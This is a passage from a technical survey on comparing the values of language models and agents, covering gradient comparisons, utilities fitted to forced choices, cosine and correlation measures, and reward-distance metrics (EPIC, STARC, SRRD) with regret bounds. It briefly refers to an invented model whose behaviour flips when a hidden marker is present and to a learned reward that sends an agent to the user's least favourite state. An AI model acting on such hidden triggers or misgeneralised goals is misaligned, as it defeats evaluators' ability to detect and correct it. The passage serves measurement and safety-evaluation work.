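No published study appears to have used either kind of gradient to measure the distance between two language models' value-laden choices, although one may exist under another name. The closest work is by Liga and colleagues, who examined eight models one at a time with a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates from an intermediate layer which word the model is about to produce, by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation built from slopes. With it, the researchers could distinguish moral questions from questions of prudence, manners, taste or evidence, even when the prompt asked only whether something was good or bad. When they removed the direction that the lens associated with moral words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard, the model's preference for the morally better phrase weakened by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight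 models.

Their material would also suit a comparison between models. The researchers have released their 227 validated pairs of phrases. The two phrases in each pair have the same number of tokens, so a tester can compute a slope from the worse version to the better one. Each of the 14 models would then have a list of 227 slopes, and the tester could compare the lists pair by pair or by the angle between them. The log-odds are easy to define because each prompt stops just before a word of judgement, such as "justified" or "wrong", which the model has to supply.

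Gradients are harder to compare for longer responses. To decide whether an assistant has told the truth, a tester usually has a judge read the whole reply, and a verdict on sampled text cannot be differentiated. The tester has to use a differentiable substitute, such as the log-odds between two prepared replies or between two possible first words. This can mislead, since a reply that begins with "Yes" may still withhold the important part.

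Parameter gradients are also hard to store. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a thousand situations would need 16 terabytes. Random projections can shrink each gradient while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients, but the tester still needs the model's weights to compute the gradients.

### Where each kind of gradient is useful

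Input gradients work best when the inputs are themselves numbers. A bank comparing two neural networks that score loan applications can compute how each score changes with income, debt and age for thousands of real applications, and find the applicants for whom age affects the two scores differently. Computing the gradients adds little computation to the scoring and covers every feature, whereas counterfactual pairs would need a separate edit for each one.

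For language models, input gradients are most useful to a developer comparing two versions that share a tokeniser and an embedding layer. The developer can use them to scan many conversations for words that influence the new version's response much more than the old one's. They can then write counterfactual pairs around those words and measure how real edits change the responses. Someone who only wants to know how two closed models react to distress is better off starting with counterfactual pairs.

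Parameter gradients are useful to people who intend to train the models further. For example, a hospital may be choosing between two open models that currently give equally honest advice, and plan to fine-tune the one it picks on its own records. If one model's table shows that training it to be brief with doctors would also make it less forthcoming with patients, the hospital has reason to prefer the other model, or at least to test for that effect after the first few training steps.

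## Comparing utilities fitted to two models' choices

The measures so far compare how two models respond within a situation. A tester can instead have each model choose between whole outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and a new carbon tax. From many such choices, the tester estimates how highly the model ranks each outcome. The result is a utility vector, a list with one number for each outcome. Given two outcomes, the model should be more likely to choose the one with the higher number. Two models that have chosen among the same outcomes have vectors of the same length, whatever their size or tokeniser, so the tester can compare them entry by entry. Each answer is a single letter, so it doesn't need a judge to score it, as responses in rubric-scored scenario tests do.

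### From forced choices to a list of numbers

The best-known version of the method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. Their 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks the model to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose a subset to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

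Models sometimes choose an option for its letter rather than its outcome. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering A in both orders is how the model expresses indifference. They therefore ask every question in both orders and pool the answers, which turns "always A" into an even split. Pooling also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. But an even split could also hide a preference too weak to overcome the habit of answering A.

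The researchers then fit a random-utility model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies somewhat from one choice to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x with a probability of Φ(1), or 0.84. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the 500 means make up the utility vector.

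Adding 10 to every mean would not change any of these probabilities, and neither would doubling every mean and every standard deviation. The zero point and the unit of the vector are therefore conventions. This is a simple case of a general result, proved in work on reward functions, that choices do not fully determine an agent's rewards.

### How well the numbers fit

Larger models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues count 23 models in their main text but list 33 in an appendix.

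Zhou and Ackerman (2026) later repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted separate utilities for each model on four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits. This is good evidence that the choices are orderly. However, the score counts only whether the utilities predict which outcome the model favours in each pair, so it does not test whether the fitted probabilities are right.

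Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models' utility vectors and ordered the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Pairs of higher-scoring models tended to have more similar utilities. The researchers also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and found that the spread of utilities within these groups fell substantially as scores rose. They call this utility convergence and interpret it as larger models adopting more similar value systems.

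### Why capable models might rank outcomes alike

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text. Of the 33 models in their appendix, 14 are Qwen models and 9 are Llama models, so many of the comparisons are within a single family, although the researchers report the same trend across families. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They further trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two sets of human or synthetic feedback, using two training methods, and tracked how the models weighed honesty against kindness. The base model and its original training text seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. However, two base models are too few to separate the effect of the text from the effects of other differences between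 Qwen and Llama.

If the models' utilities converge because the models were trained on much of the same text, the convergence does not show that capable models in general arrive at the same values. A model trained on very different text might be just as capable yet rank the outcomes differently.

Greater knowledge could also make the vectors more alike without any change in values. One of the 500 outcomes is a 2% rise in US interest rates to fight inflation. A model that lacks knowledge of how this would affect jobs and mortgages may rank it almost at random, while two well-informed models that both value jobs will rank it similarly. MMLU measures this sort of knowledge, so ordering the models by capability also orders them by how well they understand the outcomes.

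Two models' fitted scores can be similar even when the question doesn't involve values. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models which of two US cities has more people. The scores fitted to the answers of Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-R1 14B correlated strongly with the logarithm of actual population, while those fitted to Qwen 2.5 14B's answers correlated only weakly. The first two models therefore have similar scores because both were fairly accurate about city populations.

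Measurement noise could produce the same trend. Suppose every model had the same underlying utilities, but random error made up half the variance in the small models' fitted vectors and a twentieth in the large models'. The vectors of two small models would then have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two large models 0.95. This explanation is plausible because smaller models' choices are less decisive and more often contradict each other. A tester can check it by fitting utilities separately to two halves of each model's choices and measuring how well the two vectors agree.

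These explanations are compatible, and the convergence finding does not show how much each contributes. In either case, two capable models chosen at random will already have fairly similar utility vectors. We can learn little about an update from a cosine of 0.9 between the old model and its replacement if unrelated models of the same capability also reach 0.9.

### The vectors of A, B and D

Bradley–Terry is the natural random-utility model for the invented choice between telling an unwelcome truth and withholding it. It resembles Thurstone's model but uses a logistic curve and the same amount of noise for every option. Under it, the utility of telling minus the utility of withholding equals the log-odds of telling. The table gives this difference for three situations, each written as (stakes, distress). The last row shows an extra model, made by subtracting 5 from all of A's utilities.

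| Model | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Cosine with A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| D | 8 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| A lowered by 5 | −1 | −3 | −7 | 0.11 | 1 |

For A and B, the products of matching entries add up to 8 + 4 + 0 = 12. The vectors have lengths √24 and √8, so the cosine is 12 / √192, or 0.87. The correlation is the cosine computed after subtracting each model's average from its entries. Both averages are 4/3, and subtracting them gives a correlation of 0.94.

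D's entries are exactly twice A's, so neither measure distinguishes D from A. The cosine between C and A is 1 without the marker and −1 with it, as it is for their gradients.

### Choosing between cosine and correlation

Correlation and cosine can lead to opposite conclusions. The lowered version of A prefers withholding in all three situations, and tells with a probability of only 0.27 even when the stakes are high and there is no distress. Its correlation with A is still 1 because the gaps between situations are the same, but the shift lowers its cosine with A to 0.11. The cosine is appropriate here because a utility of 0 means the model is equally likely to tell and to withhold.

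For a list of outcomes such as kayaks and carbon taxes, 0 usually has no such meaning, so the correlation is safer than the cosine. Suppose the entries for A and B were utilities of three outcomes that the models had chosen among. Adding 10 to each entry would not affect any choice between the outcomes, but it would raise the cosine from 0.87 to 0.99 while leaving the correlation at 0.94.

Mazeika and colleagues use the cosine to measure convergence between models. To test whether one model's utilities stay stable when the wording changes, they use the Pearson correlation, which is the correlation in the table. The two measures are equal if the fitting software centres every vector on 0. The reported utilities run from about −3 to 3, which suggests that the software roughly did this, but anyone repeating the comparison should centre the vectors explicitly.

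A tester who doesn't trust the sizes of the gaps between utilities can compare just the order in which the models rank the situations. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines agreement as the probability that a model orders a randomly drawn pair in the same way as a reference. With A as the reference, B agrees on two of the three pairs of situations and has a tie on the third, because distress makes no difference to B. Li calculates that 738 independently drawn pairs are enough to estimate agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to the kind of pairs the tester drew.

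### What a high figure can hide

When the news is trivial and painful, A withholds it 88% of the time and B half the time, despite a cosine of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.94. Both measures are high because, as with the gradients, the models' shared response to stakes outweighs B's disregard for distress.

Adding ten more situations like the first, with high stakes and no distress, makes this worse by raising the cosine between A and B to 0.98. The same can happen with a long list of outcomes. Suppose two models have identical utilities for 480 of 500 outcomes and exactly opposite utilities for the other 20, which all concern the treatment of animals. If the utilities are about equally large in both groups, the cosine is about 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

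Almost everyone would also rank many of the 500 outcomes the same way. Almost any model trained on human text will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact. If nine-tenths of the variance in each vector comes from a ranking that all models share, the vectors of two models with nothing else in common will still have a correlation of about 0.9. The tester can remove this common part by putting the vectors of many models on the same scale, averaging them, and comparing how each of the two models differs from the average.

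Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and the lowest correlation, between Sanders and Donald Trump, was 0.13. These figures reflect a model's impressions of the politicians, not the politicians' own choices. Still, even the simulated opponents had a correlation above 0, so a tester should not expect two models with opposed values to score 0.

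Reporting a separate figure for each topic, and looking closely at the most important trade-offs, reveals disagreements that an overall figure can hide. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake in different countries and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A replacement model that valued those lives equally could have almost the same overall utility vector.

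Murthy and colleagues go further and fit a weight for each consideration instead of a utility for each outcome. In their test, someone has baked a cake, written a poem or given a presentation and asks for an opinion. The model knows how many stars the speaker would give it and picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". The researchers assume that the utility of a reply is a weighted sum,

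U = w₁ · (information conveyed) + w₂ · (good feeling caused) + w₃ · (impression of the speaker's aims),

and estimate the weights from the replies. Applied to A and B, a fit of this kind with stakes and distress as the considerations would give the weights (4, −2) and (2, 0), so the tester would see immediately that B places no weight on distress. But the tester has to name the considerations beforehand, as with counterfactual pairs, so C's marker would get no weight unless someone thought to include it.

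### Models with more than one ordering

Chawla and colleagues argue that a utility vector often cannot describe a model, because it puts every outcome on one scale. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items: jokes, potential victims in the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, city populations, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

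Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model tends to choose x over y and y over z, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. To see whether chance could explain such violations, the researchers simulated choices from a single noisy ordering 1,000 times for each model and task. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and they persisted when the researchers held the instructions and the order of the options fixed.

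The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, the mixture picks ordering k with probability πₖ, and then either flips a fair coin, with probability αₖ, or applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the scores θ in that ordering:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ].

The table shows the effective number of orderings for two of the tasks. This number is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads over more orderings.

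| Model | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-back pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and the half-lives. The exact number of orderings is less reliable, because the method recovered up to four orderings well in tests on artificial data but did worse with five, and the fit for Qwen 2.5 on the Moral Machine did not converge properly.

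The city population results also show that a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They have no independent check that the orderings for moral questions reflect more than confusion. They also acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could produce the same pattern.

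Their test is also stricter than the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it assumes equal noise for every item, whereas the Thurstonian fit gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then x beats y with probability 0.92 but beats z with probability only 0.74, because z varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the outcomes have a single ordering. A cycle, like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is still evidence against any single ordering, since the outcome with the higher mean must win more than half the time. Such cycles were rare in the largest models tested in *Utility Engineering*, which chose among far more varied outcomes.

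When models follow several orderings, comparing a single utility vector from each can miss the difference between them entirely. Suppose one model follows each of the orderings x–y–z, y–z–x and z–x–y a third of the time. It chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 2/3. A second model follows each of the three reverse orderings a third of the time, so it chooses y over x, z over y and x over z, each with probability 2/3. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outcomes the same utility in both models, so the difference between their vectors is 0.

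Among the real models tested on the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar overall rankings, but some of their separate orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some orderings. When a user gets a single answer from a model, it may come from any of that model's orderings.

A tester can avoid the problem by comparing the models' choice probabilities on each pair before fitting utilities. In the example with opposite cycles, these probabilities differ by 1/3 on every pair. This comparison takes more data than fitting a utility vector, because the tester can no longer use choices about some pairs to estimate the rest, but it doesn't depend on how many orderings a model has.

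### Whether the numbers carry over to other tasks

Even when a single ordering fits, the sizes of the gaps may depend on how the tester asks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If a model values one hotel room at $200 and another at $150 for this person, and both cost the same, the change should be $50. They found large and persistent mismatches, particularly between the two types of question. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly refute utilities fitted to their own choices, but it is a reason to check whether a cosine, which depends on the sizes of the gaps,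 stays the same when the tester asks in another way.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. This answers the objection that the vectors depend only on how the questions were worded, but every version was a forced choice between two outcomes.

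They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they were still being asked for a preference. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affect a model's work when the outcome is only an incentive. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best, then had them write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in some prompts and from the bottom third in others.

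Judges who did not know which outcome the sponsor had offered preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work done under a plain instruction to try hard in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work and the judges could have noticed. Offering to fund something harmful reduced quality compared with offering nothing. The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, or they may put the same effort into any harmless task. Either way, two models with very different utilities could produce equally good work for the same cause.

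According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Utilities may therefore predict behavior best in tasks that resemble the original choices.

### Where fitted utilities are useful

The method suits organisations that use a model to rank options, and it needs no access to the model's weights. A foundation deciding whether to switch the model that screens its grant proposals could describe 50 possible results of its grants, such as fewer malaria deaths or a restored wetland. Asking a model to choose between every pair of results, ten times in each order, takes 24,500 one-letter answers per model. The foundation can compare the two models' choice probabilities directly, then fit utilities for each model if cycles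 are rare, and compare health and conservation results separately.

A grantmaker comparing two models should also have both rank some real proposals, because a model that prefers fewer malaria deaths in a forced choice may still favour the better-written application. A utility vector is less useful to a company whose assistant has to give people bad news. The company needs to know what the assistant tells a distressed user, and most of that can't be inferred from a ranking of outcomes.

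## Comparing reward functions by the policies they favour

A utility vector scores each outcome separately. An agent that acts over many steps, such as a warehouse robot or a game-playing program, must also weigh immediate gains against the options its next position will give it. Developers set such an agent's goals with a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. A tester who has two agents' reward functions can compare their goals directly, even for situations neither agent has met. But reward functions with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour, so the tester must remove the differences that don't affect behaviour before measuring the rest.

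### Two reward functions for one behaviour

At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, which sometimes depends partly on chance. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on all three. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

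Suppose there are only two states, x and y, the agent can choose either one at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward function R1 gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in y and 0 for each step that ends in x. R2 adds potential shaping to R1, a technique developers use to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding a robot as it gets closer to its target. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here, Φ is 0 at x and 4 at y.

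| Move | R1 | Shaping | R2 | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | +2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Each step adds half the potential of the state the agent enters. The next step subtracts that state's full potential but counts half as much, so the two cancel. Over time, only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change that. An agent that starts in y and stays there earns 2 in total under R1 and −2 under R2. If it moves to x for good, it earns 0 under R1 and −4 under R2, so staying is better by 2 under both.

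The plain distance between two reward functions is the square root of the summed squared differences over the four moves. For R1 and R2, it is √24, or 4.90. Plain distance can also be far too small. If one reward function gives 0.01 for arriving in y and another gives −0.01, they are only 0.03 apart, although they favour opposite behaviour.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that avoids both errors. They called it EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins with canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward function in a standard form:

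C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · m₀.

Here m(s) is the average reward for steps that start in state s, and m₀ is the average reward for all steps. For both averages, the tester samples states and actions from distributions they choose. If both states are equally likely, the average reward under R2 is 1.5 for steps that start in x, −2.5 for steps that start in y, and −0.5 for all steps. The reward for moving from y to x is −4, so its standard form is −4 + 0.75 + 2.5 + 0.25 = −0.5, the same as for R1.

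The tester then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. R1 and R2 have a distance of 0, and the pair in which one function gives a reward of 0.01 and the other a penalty of 0.01 has a distance of 1.

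Comparing reward functions can reveal a difference that behaviour in a single environment does not show. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. When the floor is dry and the agent moves reliably, both favour the same route. When the floor is slippery, one favours a detour that carries a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall, which carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, even though the agents would seem to have identical goals on a dry floor.

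The researchers also tested whether the distance predicts how well trained agents perform. In a simulated maze, they compared four learned reward functions with the true one. Agents trained on the two closest, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07, did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall that the agents had to go round. Agents trained on the other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly.

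They designed a fifth reward function, Mirage, to break the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, and a skilled agent has no reason to go there. The measured distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with moves sampled from the random agent, 0.00005 with moves from the skilled agent, and 0.40 with a mixture of both kinds of behaviour, which did reach the spot. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned reward functions. Mirage differs from the true reward much as model C differs from A, and a tester has to sample the rare case to find either difference.

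### What EPIC leaves in

EPIC removes differences in shaping and scale, but some of the remaining differences don't affect behaviour either. Suppose an action leads to state x or y with equal probability. A reward of 0.5 in both states then has the same average as a reward of 1 in y and 0 in x. Rewards for moves that can never happen don't matter either. Researchers call such changes S′-redistribution, because they redistribute reward among the next states s′ without changing the average.

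In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues tried to deal with the impossible moves with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses knowledge of how the environment works to rely mainly on moves that could happen. Impossible moves can still affect the distance, however. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment where the agent goes round three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy gets a total reward of 0 under both, yet the DARD distance between them is above 0.

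According to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. They built a family of distances around this result, called STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison), which take three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function with a standard form that is the same for all reward functions differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
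2. Normalise. Divide the standard form by its size, so that scale no longer matters. If every entry is 0, leave it as it is.
3. Measure. Compute an ordinary distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise uses V(s), the total reward that some fixed policy earns on average from state s:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here E is the average over the states S′ that the action can lead to, so impossible moves are excluded. The fixed policy can be any policy, such as acting at random. Under R2, random behaviour earns 1 from x and −3 from y. The move from y to x therefore becomes −4 + 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, the same value as with EPIC. For a single choice among outcomes, canonicalising and normalising amount to shifting and rescaling a utility vector.

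### Regret

A distance between reward functions is useful if it limits how much someone could lose by relying on the wrong one. This loss is called regret. Suppose a policy π₁ is replaced by a policy π₂ that is at least as good according to R2. The regret is how much worse π₂ is according to R1. If J₁ is the value of a policy under R1, a distance d is sound when there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all such pairs of policies,

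J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R1, R2).

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst possible policies, so soundness limits the share of this gap that anyone can lose. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that some pair of policies loses a share of the gap at least L times the distance. A distance that is both sound and complete is small if and only if regret is low. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric has both properties when there are finitely many states and actions.

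As a simple example, we can treat each invented assistant's log-odds of telling the user the truth as its reward for telling, and give withholding a reward of 0. We assume that three situations are equally common: important and painless news, important and painful news, and trivial and painful news. We also assume that the assistant's answer doesn't affect which situation comes next.

One policy tells only the important, painless news. Another withholds that news and tells the other two kinds. Both are worth 2 by B's standard, so switching from the first to the second loses nothing. By A's standard, the first is worth 4 and the second 0. The best policy by A's standard is worth 6 and the worst −2, so the switch loses half of the difference between best and worst. The table gives the largest such loss for each model, next to a STARC distance that uses Euclidean length both to normalise the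 reward functions and to measure the distance between them.

| Compared with A | STARC distance | Largest loss by A's standard |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.52 | 50% |
| A lowered by 5 | 1.34 | 89% |
| C, marker present | 2 | 100% |

The model made by lowering A's log-odds by 5 correlated perfectly with A in the previous section, but it is now far from A. Canonicalisation removes any amount added equally to the rewards for telling and withholding in a situation, since no policy can affect that amount. Lowering the log-odds penalises only telling, which does affect behaviour, so canonicalisation keeps the penalty.

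EPIC has a weaker guarantee. Its bound on regret depends on the size of the rewards in R1 instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the rewards are in the hundreds but the best policy earns only 1 point more than the worst, a loss of 0.9 is negligible relative to the rewards, even though it is nearly all the agent could lose. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the EPIC distance between two reward functions can be above 0 even when they rank all policies the same way.

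Unlike STARC, EPIC doesn't depend on a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound that covers the optimal policies in any environment, as long as the tester's sample includes the moves those policies make. They also point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. For instance, if the next state is always random, the agent's actions make no difference, so regret is 0 for any pair of reward functions. STARC is more useful when a developer knows where an agent will operate, but a developer who expects the agent to end up somewhere unforeseen has a reason to compute EPIC as well.

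### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between reward functions, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret, counting only optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric of the same general form. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in regret that each metric accounts for, which is about 61% for EPIC and about 73% for the STARC metric.

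The later steps, normalising and measuring, also affect the correlation. Using absolute instead of squared differences for both raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One unsuitable combination lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form from 0.778 to 0.052. The environments were small and random, so the exact figures may not hold for a real robot, but EPIC's standard form did worse than STARC's in 40 of the 42 combinations.

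The researchers then tried a STARC metric on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so they had to estimate distances from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

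The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values. That can't fully explain the errors, since the estimate for a reward function and its negative was below the true distance of 2. Independent noise in the two standard forms would explain both the overestimates and the underestimate, because it weakens any correlation, positive or negative, and so pulls all distances towards √2 (about 1.41), the distance between unrelated reward functions.

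### Setting a tolerance

In Reacher, a developer with a tolerance of 0.5 would have rejected a reward function that favours the same behaviour as the original. Before setting a tolerance, the developer should therefore add random shaping to the original reward function several times and estimate the distance to each copy, to see how large the estimate can be when the real distance is 0. If the estimates are around 0.9, the developer needs more samples or a better estimate of V before using the measure to claim that two reward functions are approximately equal.

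A tolerance also belongs to one particular version of the measure. Skalse and colleagues prove that all sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. For any two of them, d and d′, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that

ℓ · d(R1, R2) ≤ d′(R1, R2) ≤ u · d(R1, R2)

for every pair of reward functions. All these distances agree on which pairs are exactly equivalent, and when one of them shrinks towards 0, so do the others. But if ℓ is 0.5 and u is 3, a distance of 0.1 under one measure can be anything from 0.05 to 0.3 under another. Two measures can even disagree about which of two candidates is closer to the original. The constants can also change with the environment, so a threshold that worked for one robot may be wrong for the next.

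Ideally, the developer would decide how much regret is acceptable and work backwards. If U were 1 and the developer could accept a loss of 5% of the gap between the best and worst policies, the tolerance would be 0.05. In practice, provable bounds are often too loose for this. EPIC's bound on regret is

16K · ‖R1‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R1‖ is the size of R1 and K reflects how well the sample covers the moves that optimal policies make. In the two-state example, with the four moves weighted equally, K is 4. Taking ‖R1‖ as the root-mean-square reward, 0.71, the bound comes to about 90 times the distance. The best policy earns only 2 more than the worst, so the bound rules nothing out until the distance falls below about 0.02. For most real systems, developers will have to calibrate by training agents on a few reward functions at different distances and measuring what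 they lose.

### When most moves are missing from the data

These distances also assume that the tester can look up the reward for a wide range of moves. That is easy if the tester has the complete reward function as software, but if the tester has only records of an agent's steps and their rewards, most conceivable moves are missing. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 ways to pair a starting cell with a destination, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves.

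Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC. They gave every move between eight states a reward of 1, added random shaping, and computed EPIC's standard form for one of the moves 1,000 times. With no moves missing, the result was always the same, as it should be. The standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing, and to 7.36 with about 77% missing, when the leftover shaping was much larger than the reward.

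SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) adds further averages to the standard form and computes them from the moves the agent made. Under certain assumptions about which moves are missing, SRRD's proven upper limit on leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's. In a simulated grid where agents could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did little better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of 0.

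The researchers also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, in settings that included video games, robot tasks and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests, although the difference ranged from 1 percentage point worse to 15 better. Their main experiments don't include STARC. They object that its standard form needs the value V of every state, and computing this takes a lot of work in a large environment. That is a fair point about computation, but estimating V for one fixed policy is still easier than training a new agent for each reward function, and the estimate can come from the same simulator.

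### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

A tester who has no reward function can try to infer one from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions usually still fit the behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A, then B, then C, but the agent has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

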